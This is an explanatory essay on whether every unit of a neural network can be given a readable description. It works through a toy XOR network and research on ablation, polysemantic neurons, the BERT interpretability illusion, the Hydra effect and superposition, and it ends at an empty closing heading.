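# Can Every Unit of a Neural Network Be Given a Readable Explanation?

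## What would it mean to explain every unit?

An artificial neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another through a long series of small calculations. The input may represent the pixels of a photograph or the words of a question, and the output may represent the name of an object or the next word of an answer. Engineers choose the network's layout, and an automatic procedure called training adjusts millions or billions of internal settings until the outputs are good, so nobody writes the rules that turn inputs into outputs. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that studies the parts inside a trained network to try to work out how it produces its results.

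An obvious way to start explaining a neural network is to describe in plain words what each unit does. Many researchers gave up on this because single units seemed to respond to unrelated things. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) reopened the question with an estimate that roughly 90% of the neurons in one language model have one main job, when positive and negative activations are considered separately. That figure depends on how one counts weak activations, and its importance depends on what one wants from an explanation.

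A unit is any single element of a network that holds one number, its activation, while the network runs. The activation changes from input to input, and a unit "fires" when its activation is clearly different from zero. Units sit in layers, and each layer computes its activations from those in earlier layers. Every connection between two units has a weight, a number that multiplies whatever passes along it. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for all inputs. A neuron is a unit that adds up the weighted activations reaching it, adds a constant (the bias), and puts the total through a nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so ReLU(3) is 3 and ReLU(−2) is 0.

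Most language models are transformers, which cut text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a running vector, a list of numbers, for each token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced the idea of this vector as a residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. Each layer contains a block of neurons called an MLP (multilayer perceptron). *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes each of these neurons as adding its activation times one fixed vector to the stream. Many recent models use smoother functions than ReLU, so a neuron's activation can also be negative, in which case the neuron subtracts its vector. Image generators also have units, including the coordinates of a latent space, the space of internal vectors from which they make pictures.

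### A network small enough to explain

Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, each either 0 (off) or 1 (on). Its output should be 1 when exactly one input is on, and 0 otherwise. Computer scientists call this function XOR, or "exclusive or". The example comes from the textbook *Deep Learning* by Ian Goodfellow and his co-authors, in a chapter that Ma (2025), in *Deep Learning Book 6.1*, summarises. Two neurons and an output unit are enough:

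h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

output = h1 − 2·h2

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The neuron h1 counts the inputs that are on, and h2 stays at zero unless both are on. The output unit subtracts 2 from the count when h2 is active, so the output in the last row is 0.

The ReLU is essential. Without it, the network could compute only a weighted sum plus a constant, a·x1 + b·x2 + c. The first three rows require c = 0, b = 1 and a = 1, which makes the fourth output 2 instead of 0. More layers would not help, because a stack of linear layers always reduces to a single one, as 1Cademy's *Solution to the XOR Problem* points out. Without its ReLUs, the network above reduces to 2 − (x1 + x2), which outputs 2, 1, 1 and 0.

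Researchers often test what a part does by ablation, which means switching it off, or fixing it at its average, and seeing what changes. With h2 at zero, the outputs become 0, 1, 1 and 2. The network now only counts, and three of the four rows are still right. With h2 fixed at its average over the four rows, 0.25, the outputs become −0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and every row is wrong. The result therefore depends partly on the kind of ablation and on which inputs the researcher tries. Ablation also works on large networks. Bau Lab's *Neuron Interpretation* recounts an experiment on an image generator in which switching off twenty units removed more than half of the tree pixels from the generated pictures.

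### Four demands on an explanation

The three lines of arithmetic above already explain the network completely and exactly. The same goes for the largest models, since anyone who has the weights can write out a formula for every unit that is correct on every possible input. *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, from the AI company Anthropic, says that the company's researchers "understand the math of the trained network exactly" but do not understand why that math leads to the behaviour people see.

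The dispute, then, is about whether there is an explanation that people can read. Qwen3-8B, an open language model from Alibaba and a fairly small one, has 36 layers of 12,288 MLP neurons, or 442,368 in all, and the formula for each involves thousands of weights. A readable replacement for all that would have to meet four demands:

- Coverage: every unit has a description.
- Generality: each description holds on all inputs, including those nobody has looked at.
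- Faithfulness: the description matches what the network computes, and does not merely sound plausible.
- Usability: a person can take it in and do something with it, such as predict the network's behaviour.

A project can easily meet some of these and miss the rest. The *Neuron Persona Library*, an online project, covers all 442,368 neurons in Qwen3-8B. Its makers pushed each neuron up and then down while asking the model "Who are you?" In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI; pushing one neuron produced "I am a smallpox virus." A second AI model sorted and labelled the replies, but no human has checked the labels, and they all rest on a single prompt. The pushes were also very large, between 0.5 and 1.25 times the typical size of the whole residual stream, so the labels are weak evidence about what a neuron does in ordinary use.

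Generality can fail even in the toy network. The description "h2 fires only when both inputs are on" is true of every row in the table. But if the inputs can take other values, x1 = 1.5 with x2 = 0 gives h2 = 0.5, although one input is off. The description "h2 measures how far the sum of the inputs exceeds 1" still holds, but it is less intuitive. Something similar happens in real models. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, cites work on the language model BERT in which human annotators gave the same internal direction very different meanings depending on which dataset the examples came from. Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several seemingly unrelated things, also threaten generality.

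A label that holds on ordinary inputs is good enough for many purposes. But part of the reason for studying these models is to predict what they will do in situations unlike those in their training data. In the forum post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) traces this motive to the field's early papers. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to reach some other practical goal.

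Faithfulness is a separate matter, because a description can predict every output correctly and still misdescribe the mechanism. On the four rows of the table, the toy network behaves exactly as if it computed the difference between its inputs, |x1 − x2|. This account is short and memorable, but it is false, because no unit subtracts one input from the other. When both inputs are 0.5, the difference is 0, but the network outputs 1. With only three units, the mistake is easy to catch by looking at the weights. In large networks, Sharkey and colleagues write, it is often hard to tell a faithful explanation from a plausible one, and they complain that researchers have commonly treated hypotheses as conclusions.

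The bare formula fails only on usability, and a long enough list of readable sentences may fail there too. At ten seconds each, reading one sentence for every MLP neuron in Qwen3-8B would take more than 1,200 hours, and the reader would still have to work out how the neurons act together. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) makes the same point about rule-based models. Each rule may be simple, but when there are very many, nobody can work out the model's decision just by thinking.

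### One input or all of them

A local explanation describes what a network does on one input or a narrow set of inputs. A global explanation describes what the network, or one of its units, does on all inputs. Sharkey and colleagues trace local explanations to the question of why a model made a particular decision, and global explanations to the question of how a model solves a general class of problems.

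For the toy network, a local explanation of the second row would be that x2 raised h1 to 1, h1 raised the output to 1, and h2 played no part. This is correct, but h2 affects the output only in the fourth row, so someone who had studied only the first three would wrongly conclude that h2 does nothing.

Local explanations can also contradict each other. Suppose again that the inputs can take any value. While their sum is between 0 and 1, a small increase in x1 raises the output by the same amount. Once the sum passes 1, the output equals 2 − (x1 + x2), so the same increase lowers it. "Increasing x1 raises the output" and "increasing x1 lowers the output" are therefore both true locally. A global explanation has to include the condition that decides between them, which here takes one sentence: the output is zero for sums below 0, equals the sum between 0 and 1, and falls as the sum rises past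 1.

### Parts and wholes

A global explanation may concern a single unit or the whole network, and success with one does not guarantee success with the other. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) called the whole-network case simulatability and the single-unit case decomposability, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses these terms to classify its models. A model has simulatability if a person can hold all of it in mind at once and work through every step from input to prediction by hand in a reasonable time. It has decomposability if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning.

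The toy network, with six weights and three biases, has both. That fits Lipton's argument that no type of model is readable by nature. A very deep decision tree or an unwieldy list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network, so a lot depends on size. Any size limit is partly a guess. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) suggests that a linear regression with two variables or a decision tree two levels deep is small enough for a person of normal cognition. There is no standard test either. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) measured simulatability with multiple-choice questions about a formula's output, and decomposability with questions about how the formula behaves when one of its variables changes.

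By either standard, a person could not come close to simulating a model with billions of weights. Asking for a readable explanation of every unit is asking for decomposability, a weaker property than simulatability. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a review, treats the two as levels, and counts a decomposable model as simulatable only if it is also self-contained enough for a person to reason about as a whole. A complete and correct set of unit labels could therefore still leave the network unexplained.

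Decomposability also has a weakness, because the meaning of one part can depend on which other parts the model includes. Lipton illustrates this with a linear model of flu risk. The weight on vaccination is a single, seemingly clear number for how strongly vaccination is associated with flu, but it may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or immune deficiency.

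### What makes a unit fire, and what it does next

A description of a unit can cover what makes it fire or what it does to later units, and neither follows from the other. In the toy network, "fires when both inputs are on" describes what makes h2 fire, and "takes 2 off the output" describes its effect. If one weight is changed so that the output is h1 − h2 instead of h1 − 2·h2, the four outputs become 0, 1, 1 and 1, and the network computes "at least one input is on". h2 still fires in the same cases, so a label based on firing alone would be identical for the two networks, although they compute different functions.

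To find what causes a unit to activate, researchers usually collect the inputs that activate it most strongly and look for what these have in common. Sharkey and colleagues warn that this method reveals only correlations and often produces plausible interpretations even for arbitrary directions. To find a unit's effects, researchers ablate it, or replace its activation with the one it had on another input, and observe what changes downstream. Sharkey and colleagues recommend describing both causes and effects where possible. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) do this for a language model by tracing which earlier neurons drive a given neuron and how later ones use its output.

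Whether a neuron looks readable can depend on the choice between explaining when it activates and explaining what it does. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. It activates on a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on another about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron adds "John" to the residual stream, which connects two prompts that otherwise look unrelated. An automated description of when the neuron activates did not mention the name.

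However, effects are not always simpler than causes. A neuron adds the same vector to the stream every time, apart from its size and sign, but later layers respond to the whole stream, and the rest of it varies. Likewise, in the toy network, the effect of a small rise in x1 depended on the value of x2.

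## Does a unit do the same job on every input?

A trained unit always computes the same formula, but it can matter in different ways on different inputs, as x1 does in the toy network. One argument concludes from this that fixed labels are impossible:

- A trained unit computes the same formula on every input.
- What its activation signifies, and what it does to the output, depends on the input and on the other units.
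- A label describes one such role.
- Therefore no single label is true of the unit on all inputs.

Anthropic writes that "the activation of one neuron can mean different things in different contexts." Its researchers found a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They also cite a neuron in an image classifier that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

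The philosopher Freiesleben reaches a similar conclusion in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023). He sets two conditions for saying that part of a network represents a concept. The part must be active when the concept is present, and removing or changing the part must remove or change what the concept contributes to the prediction. He finds only very weak evidence that single units meet both conditions.

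Duede (2023) argues in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* that if every unit helps to represent everything, then altering one weight or retraining the network changes what all the units contribute, so there is no reason to expect any unit to have a meaning of its own. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* offers some support for this. It compared five models trained from different random starting points and found that only 1–5% of neurons had counterparts that consistently activated on the same inputs. But even if a unit's meaning is an accident of training, the unit could still keep that meaning on every input once training is over.

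### The argument applied to the toy network

The label "signals that exactly one input is on" fits the neuron h1 on the input (1, 0) but not on (1, 1), where h1 is active and both inputs are on. A researcher who had seen only (1, 0) could think the label was good, because h1 takes the value 1 there and raises the output to 1.

However, "counts the inputs that are on" is true of h1 in all four rows. If the inputs can be any numbers, "adds up the inputs, and gives zero if the total is negative" is still true. h1 also always adds its own value to the output, even in the last row, where h2 subtracts the same amount.

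The argument's weak step is the claim that a label describes only one role, because a good label can cover several situations that look different from outside. A label based on too few inputs may fail, but it doesn't follow that every label must. Researchers have to check unit by unit whether a better label exists, and a neuron that responds to cats and cars may not have one.

The word "role" is also ambiguous. A unit may have several unrelated triggers, or later units may use the same activation in different ways. Other neurons may switch on or off and change the calculation around the unit, or they may compensate when a researcher removes it. Each possibility requires different evidence.

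### Unrelated triggers and the BERT illusion

The best-known evidence on triggers is the BERT study that Sharkey and colleagues cite. BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, fed it 624,712 sentences from four datasets:

| Dataset | Kind of text | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| QQP | Questions from the website Quora | 164,246 |
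| QNLI | Wikipedia passages for question answering | 58,645 |
| Wiki | Random English Wikipedia text | 203,736 |
| Books | Online novels | 198,085 |

For each sentence, the researchers recorded the 768 numbers that BERT's last layer produces at a special marker. They call each number a neuron, although it is an element of the layer's output vector, not an MLP neuron. They picked some of these neurons at random and read the ten sentences in each dataset that activated each one most.

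Each of three datasets, taken alone, would have supported a confident label for unit 221, but the three labels have nothing in common. Its top Quora questions were about the meaning of songs, such as "Angel" by Eric Clapton. In the QNLI dataset, its top sentences described historical events and began with a date. In the novels, they described people taking something out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase.

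To find out how common this was, the researchers had two annotators look at each set of ten sentences. The annotators knew which dataset the sentences came from, but not whether they were top sentences or chosen at random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for 25 units, compared with 14% of 29 random sets. Across the datasets, a unit had 2.5 different patterns on average.

The researchers also tested 33 random directions, which are arbitrary weighted mixtures of all 768 units. Both annotators found patterns in 82% of these, though nobody would expect BERT to use an arbitrary mixture for one particular purpose. A readable set of top sentences is therefore poor evidence that a unit does a particular job.

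Bolukbasi and colleagues give three causes:

- The datasets cover different kinds of language. A simple linear classifier could tell with high accuracy which dataset a sentence came from.
- BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the sentences at the far end of almost any direction tend to resemble one another.
- People see patterns that are not there. One annotator reported 0.56 patterns per set and another 1.6.

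The evidence for the second cause is modest. The researchers measured how closely the distances among a unit's top sentences matched the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score was 0.026 for readable directions and 0.010 for unreadable ones. The difference is statistically clear, but both scores are small.

Some units did track the frequency of the same word in all four datasets. The researchers sorted sentences into five equal groups by a unit's activation and checked whether a given word's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group. Within a single dataset, this happened for 23–30% of unit-word pairs, against about 1.7% by chance. It happened in all four datasets for only 1.9% of pairs, though chance alone would have produced almost none.

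The researchers therefore distinguish global directions, which have the same meaning for any input, from dataset-level directions, which have a meaning only within one kind of text. Their results show that labels from one dataset often fail on another, but not that unit 221 changed its job. The unit may encode the same complicated mixture of properties throughout, with each dataset revealing a different part of it.

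### The same activation with different effects

A unit's trigger can also stay the same while its effect changes from input to input. In the toy network, for example, the effect of x1 on the output depends on x2.

In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) describe how a neuron in an image classifier could do different jobs on different inputs. In their hypothetical example, neuron A responds to cat ears, car wheels and clock faces, and neuron B responds to dog noses, dumbbells and car wheels. A later "car" neuron has a threshold high enough that it fires only when A and B are both active. The same activation of A then counts towards "car" if B is active but has no effect on the car neuron if B is silent. The network can use B to resolve the ambiguity in A, which a person looking at A alone cannot do.

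The size of an activation also matters. Black and colleagues multiplied all the activations in one layer of InceptionV1, an image classifier, by the same number. This kept the proportions between the units the same, but it could change the predicted class, for example from cougar to cheetah. The researchers accept that large multiplications push a network outside its normal range, where meanings might be expected to break down. They wanted to know where that range ends.

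### Linear regions

In a ReLU network, the changing effects have an exact mathematical description. Each neuron is either off (at zero) or on. As long as the pattern of on and off neurons stays the same, nothing nonlinear is left, and the whole network reduces to one weighted sum plus a constant. The toy network has three such patterns:

| Sum of inputs | h1 | h2 | The network computes |
|---|---|---|---|
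| 0 or less | off | off | 0 |
| Above 0, up to 1 | on | off | x1 + x2 |
| Above 1 | on | on | 2 − (x1 + x2) |

Two neurons could have 2² = 4 patterns, but h2 can never be on while h1 is off, because a sum above 1 is also above 0. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2018) gives an upper bound of k^N patterns for a network with N hidden neurons, where each neuron's function consists of k straight pieces. The inputs that share a pattern form a convex polytope, a region with flat sides and no dents.

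For ReLU, k is 2, so a layer of 512 neurons could have up to 2^512 patterns, a number with 155 digits. The actual number is lower, as in the toy network, but Black and colleagues note that it still grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

Current language models mostly use smoother functions, but something similar holds for each individual input. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) took Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models and held certain nonlinear terms constant at their values for a particular input. A purely linear map then reproduced the model's output vector for that input with a relative error of around one part in a million. This explanation is very precise but local, since each input needs its own map.

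A unit can do the same job in every region, so one label can fit it even when the network has an enormous number of regions. In the toy network, the effect of x1 changes from region to region, but h1 adds its value to the output in all three.

Black and colleagues make the most careful case that a unit's role can change. They argue that the same direction may need a different interpretation in another region, where a different set of neurons is on. They add that neighbouring regions usually compute similar things, since crossing a boundary switches only one neuron. When they grouped inputs to GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, only by which neurons were on, the groups often made sense. One contained "http" and "https", and another contained various terms for patients in medical trials.

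Their own experiments also count against the strongest form of the claim. They used a standard statistical method to find recurring combinations of activations in GPT-2 Small and InceptionV1. Most of these combinations seemed to keep a single meaning across regions, even though individual neurons still looked highly polysemantic. In InceptionV1, boundaries were only slightly denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class. When the researchers scaled activations up, the network's predicted class often changed where there were few boundaries, contrary to what they had expected.

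### When other parts compensate

Ablation can mislead because the rest of the network may react to the loss of a part. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played.

For each prompt, the researchers replaced one layer's output with its output on other prompts, then compared two measures of the layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the score of the model's preferred answer. The total effect is how much that score changes after the replacement, including the effect of any resulting changes in later layers. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. This is unexpected, because damage to one layer should also disrupt the layers after it,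 making the total effect at least as large.

Attention layers move information between tokens. When the researchers disabled attention layer 18 in one example, attention layer 20 contributed much more. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, also lowered it less. When the disabled layer was in the middle of the network, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score.

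A common explanation for such backups is dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. This model was trained without dropout, so its backups must have another cause, which the researchers did not identify.

The formula y = x + f shows how an ablation can mislead. Normally x carries some value u, and f is 0. If x fails to carry u, f supplies it instead. Removing x therefore leaves y unchanged, which makes x appear to do nothing, although it supplies the entire output of the intact network.

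This weakens one of Freiesleben's arguments. He cites an experiment on image classifiers in which removing a unit reduced performance on the relevant class by only about 8% on average, and by 50% in one extreme case. He takes the small losses as evidence that the units do not represent those classes. If other units compensate, the losses understate what the removed unit normally does. But we can't assume they do, because McGrath and colleagues tested a language model and removed whole layers, not single neurons.

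The Hydra effect also supports the changing-roles argument only indirectly, because it occurs after someone damages a network and the argument is about ordinary inputs. A part that compensates for the damage may not have changed its job, since a rule such as "supply u if x fails to" describes f both before and after the damage. McGrath and colleagues do draw one lesson for labels, which is that some MLP neurons may have no clear meaning in terms of the input text because they respond to the model's own calculations.

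### Lists, conditions and abstractions

Someone who wants to keep labels can reply to these objections in three ways. The simplest is to let a label be a list, such as "cat faces or car fronts". *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* presents a method that finds several roles for one neuron, including some that a researcher would miss by looking only at its highest activations. *NeuronScope* (2026) groups a neuron's activations and explains each group separately.

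A list of features, or properties of the input, may describe one neuron well and still make the network harder to understand. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that neurons with simple meanings are appealing because a person might read the network's algorithm directly from them. A positive weight from a "wheel" neuron to a "car" neuron would need no further explanation. But if two connected neurons each stand for five features, the single weight between them governs 25 possible connections, as *What are polysemantic neurons* points out. A path through six such neurons could stand for 5⁶ = 15,625 chains of features. Most of these chains may never matter, but the lists do not show which ones do.

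The conditional description "raises the output if x2 is off and lowers it if x2 is on" is true of x1 on all four rows of the table, but it describes one unit by mentioning another. In a large network the conditions could involve thousands of units, and in the worst case the description would need a separate clause for every linear region. Black and colleagues propose grouping similar regions together, which would shorten the description. They say they do not yet know how to break the description into parts that a person can understand separately, and they are unsure whether the benefits of the approach outweigh its drawbacks.

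The remaining option is a more abstract description, like "counts the inputs". The most thorough example is for an attention head, one of the parallel parts of an attention layer, in GPT-2 Small. This head had puzzled researchers because it consistently favoured the wrong answer on certain narrow tasks. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) found a rule that explains this. If earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, the head lowers that word's score. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again. The head makes "love" less likely, which helps the correct answer, "war".

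To test the rule, the researchers removed everything the head does apart from copy suppression. On a large collection of web text, 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions remained. The same rule explains some of the compensation after damage, without the head taking on a new job. If a researcher disables the parts that predict a repeated word, the head has less to suppress, so the word's score falls by less than expected. In one narrow task, this head and a similar one explained 39% of the compensation.

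This is the best evidence that a part can seem to change roles while following one rule, but the rule is incomplete. It leaves almost a quarter of the head's effect unexplained, and McDougall and colleagues do not explain exactly when the head suppresses a word or how strongly. A reader also cannot apply the rule from the text alone, because it depends on what the earlier layers have predicted.

Individual neurons can sometimes be described in a similar way. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* describes some by their function within the model, such as switching off attention heads. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) suggests that the BERT illusion may not affect neurons that promote a particular next word, because that effect should be the same in any context. For each of these neurons, the prompts that activated it most came from at least two kinds of text. But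 the study looked only at the strongest activations, and it notes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reaches its maximum in only one kind of text.

A label can also be too abstract. "Passes on its weighted sum when that is positive" is true of every ReLU neuron on every input, so it doesn't distinguish one neuron from another. A true label therefore always exists, but the changing-roles argument gives reason to doubt that there is one that is also short and informative.

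### When a list is too long

No fixed number of entries separates an explanation from a record. The complete list of h1's values in the toy network is 0, 1, 1 and 2. With 20 inputs instead of two, the list would need 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 entries, while the description "counts the inputs that are on" would stay the same length. The description also gives the right value for combinations nobody has tried, which a list of past observations cannot do.

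A list of roles is therefore still useful if each entry covers many inputs and correctly predicts how the unit responds to new ones. "Cat faces or car fronts" could meet that standard. A list that grows with every new dataset does not, and unit 221's list looked like it was growing this way after only three datasets. Even a list that works for a single neuron can fail to explain the network once a reader has to follow every combination of entries from one layer to the next.

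The acceptable length of an explanation depends on its purpose. In a 2022 essay for the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of interpretability papers, Chris Olah argues that people often want a short explanation but should expect work at least as hard as reverse engineering a large computer program. He points out that engineers have often come to understand very large programs eventually, even from the binary code alone. On that view, thousands of pages about a network could still count as an explanation, provided people can study one part without keeping all the others in mind. Conditional labels could prevent this, because each one refers to other units.

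## Why would a network give one unit several jobs?

The earliest report of polysemantic neurons that Black and colleagues could find dates from 2016, and neuroscientists call a related phenomenon in brains "mixed selectivity". The cause affects how well a neuron can be labeled. If training packs unrelated features into one neuron to save space, the best possible label is a list of those features. But a better description could replace the list if the neuron's responses are variations on a theme, and a better network could make it unnecessary if they result from bad design.

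The best-known explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions. A direction is a fixed set of proportions among the units of a layer. In a layer with two units, a feature with the direction (1, 0) activates only the first unit, while one with the direction (0.6, 0.8) activates both. Features do not interfere if their directions are at right angles, but a layer with m units has room for only m such directions. It can fit many more if small overlaps are acceptable.

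### The toy model

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) argues that there are far more useful features than neurons, and that most of these features are rare. For example, language models know about people with only a modest public presence, including several of the researchers themselves, who guess that they come up in far fewer than one in a million tokens. A neuron reserved for such a person would almost always be inactive.

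To test the idea, they built small networks and invented the features, so that they knew exactly what there was to find. The input x is a list of n numbers, one for each feature. Each number is 0 with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze the list into m units, where m is smaller than n, and then reconstruct it:

h = W·x

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀ·h + b)

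W is a table of weights in which each column is one feature's direction. The second line measures how much h overlaps with each direction, adds a bias b and applies the ReLU. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the squared differences between x and x′, counting the more important features more heavily.

With five features and two units, the features the network represented depended on sparsity. When every feature was always active, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and did not represent the rest. At 80% sparsity, it represented four features as two pairs of opposites. At 90%, it represented all five, in directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced the basic results.

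Two features can share one unit if they have opposite signs. Feature A sets the unit to 1 and feature B sets it to −1. If only A is active, the outputs before the ReLU are 1 for A and −1 for B, and the ReLU turns the −1 into 0. If both are fully active, they cancel out and the network detects neither.

### Five features in two dimensions

In a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart. The overlap between two directions of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.309 for neighbours and −0.809 for features two steps apart. Suppose that only feature 1 is active, with the value 1:

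| Feature | Overlap with h | After ReLU, no bias | After ReLU, bias of −0.309 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.691 |
| 2 | 0.309 | 0.309 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.809 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.809 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.309 | 0.309 | 0 |

The ReLU removes the negative readings, and the bias removes the false positive ones. It also lowers the correct reading to 0.691, but training can compensate by making the directions longer. With a length of 1.203 and a bias of −0.447, the reading for feature 1 is 1 and the other readings are 0.

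Now suppose that features 1 and 3 are both active:

| Feature | Overlap with 1 | Overlap with 3 | Sum | After ReLU, bias of −0.309 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.809 | 0.191 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.309 | 0.309 | 0.618 | 0.309 |
| 3 | −0.809 | 1 | 0.191 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.809 | 0.309 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.5 | 0 |

The network's output shows feature 2, which is absent, and neither of the two features that are present. Changing the bias for all features cannot fix this, because the false reading is higher than the true ones before the bias is added. Lengthening the directions only makes the false reading larger.

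Neighbouring features cause fewer errors. If features 1 and 2 are both active, each has a sum of 1.309, which the bias reduces to 1, and the other three read 0. The network therefore recovers five of the ten possible pairs correctly. Elhage and colleagues found that training arranges features in ways that reduce these errors. Features that always occurred together ended up at right angles if there was room and side by side if not, while features that never occurred together ended up opposite each other.

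The pentagon is therefore useful only if features rarely occur together. If each feature is active 50% of the time, independently of the others, 84% of inputs with at least one active feature have two or more. That figure falls to 10% if each is active 5% of the time, and to 2% if each is active 1% of the time. Even common features can share space safely if they never occur together.

### Capacity and interference

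Superposition is a trade-off between representing more features and keeping them apart. For a version of the toy model without the ReLU, Elhage and colleagues write the error roughly as the sum of two terms, where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i and Wᵢ is its direction:

- Σ Iᵢ(1 − |Wᵢ|²)², which gets smaller as the network represents more features
- Σ Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)², summed over all pairs of different features, which gets larger as their directions overlap

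Without the ReLU, a network never benefits from representing more features than it has dimensions. With it, negative overlaps cause no error as long as only one feature is active, and a negative bias also removes the error from small positive overlaps. But as superposition formed, interference made the toy networks more than three times as vulnerable to small input changes designed to fool them.

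Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, measured how much space each feature gets. They define the capacity of feature i as

Cᵢ = (Wᵢ·Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

where the sum includes feature i itself. This is 1 for a feature with a dimension to itself and 0 for one that the network ignores. For the pentagon, it is 1 / (1 + 2 × 0.309² + 2 × 0.809²) = 0.4. The five features together use 5 × 0.4 = 2, which is all the capacity that two dimensions have.

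The best way to divide up limited capacity is to keep giving it to whichever feature reduces the error most. In the network that Scherlis and colleagues analysed, the most important features get a full dimension each, less important ones share, and the least important get nothing. A feature of importance v shares if

2λ/(k − 1) < v < λ

where λ is a cut-off that depends partly on how much room there is, and k is the feature's kurtosis, which is high if the feature is usually near zero and occasionally large. Take a feature that is zero except for one time in 20, when it takes one of two opposite values. Its kurtosis is 20, so it shares if its importance is between about a tenth of λ and λ. If such a feature is active at least a third of the time, k is 3 or less and sharing is never the best solution.

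### Why the neuron axes matter

The two units in the pentagon apply no nonlinear function, so they are not neurons. The readings depend only on the lengths of the five directions and the angles between them, so rotating all five by the same angle would not change any reading. There is therefore no reason for either unit to have a meaning of its own. The same is true of the coordinates of a language model's residual stream.

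In a layer of neurons, rotating the activations does make a difference, because the ReLU acts on each neuron separately. ReLU turns the activations (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees first gives (1.414, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The neuron axes therefore differ from all other directions, and Elhage and colleagues call them a privileged basis. This encourages features to line up with neurons during training, though superposition can outweigh the effect.

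Both effects appeared when they added a ReLU to the hidden units. With ten features and five neurons, every neuron represented one feature as long as the features were active at least half the time. When features were active 20–50% of the time, three neurons still represented one feature each, while the other two shared three features. When features were active 8% of the time or less, all five neurons were polysemantic.

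A further experiment showed that networks can calculate with features in superposition as well as store them. A network with 40 neurons had to compute the absolute values of 100 features. At medium sparsity, many neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for one or more others. Such a neuron's strongest activations would seem to represent a single feature and its weaker ones a mixture, which is similar to what researchers had already seen in language models.

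### Sharing without a shortage

A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose a layer has two neurons and only two features to represent. Feature A raises the activation of both neurons, and feature B raises the first and lowers the second. The features' directions are at right angles, so the features do not interfere, but each neuron responds to both. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives this as one of three ways this can happen.

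Sharing can also be an accident of training. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes a study by Lecomte and colleagues of networks with enough neurons for every feature. Training starts from random weights, which may happen to favour the same neuron for two features. Noise, or a penalty that keeps most activations low, can then preserve the arrangement. Lecomte and colleagues proved this for simplified networks and observed it in trained ones. The survey therefore sets a higher standard of evidence for superposition. Researchers have to show that they can recover more features from a layer than it has units, which no set of neuron labels can show.

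Some neurons may only look polysemantic. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that inputs about different concepts may contain the same word, such as "bank" in texts about rivers and savings. A neuron that responds to the word would seem to respond to two unrelated concepts.

### Cammarata's rival explanation

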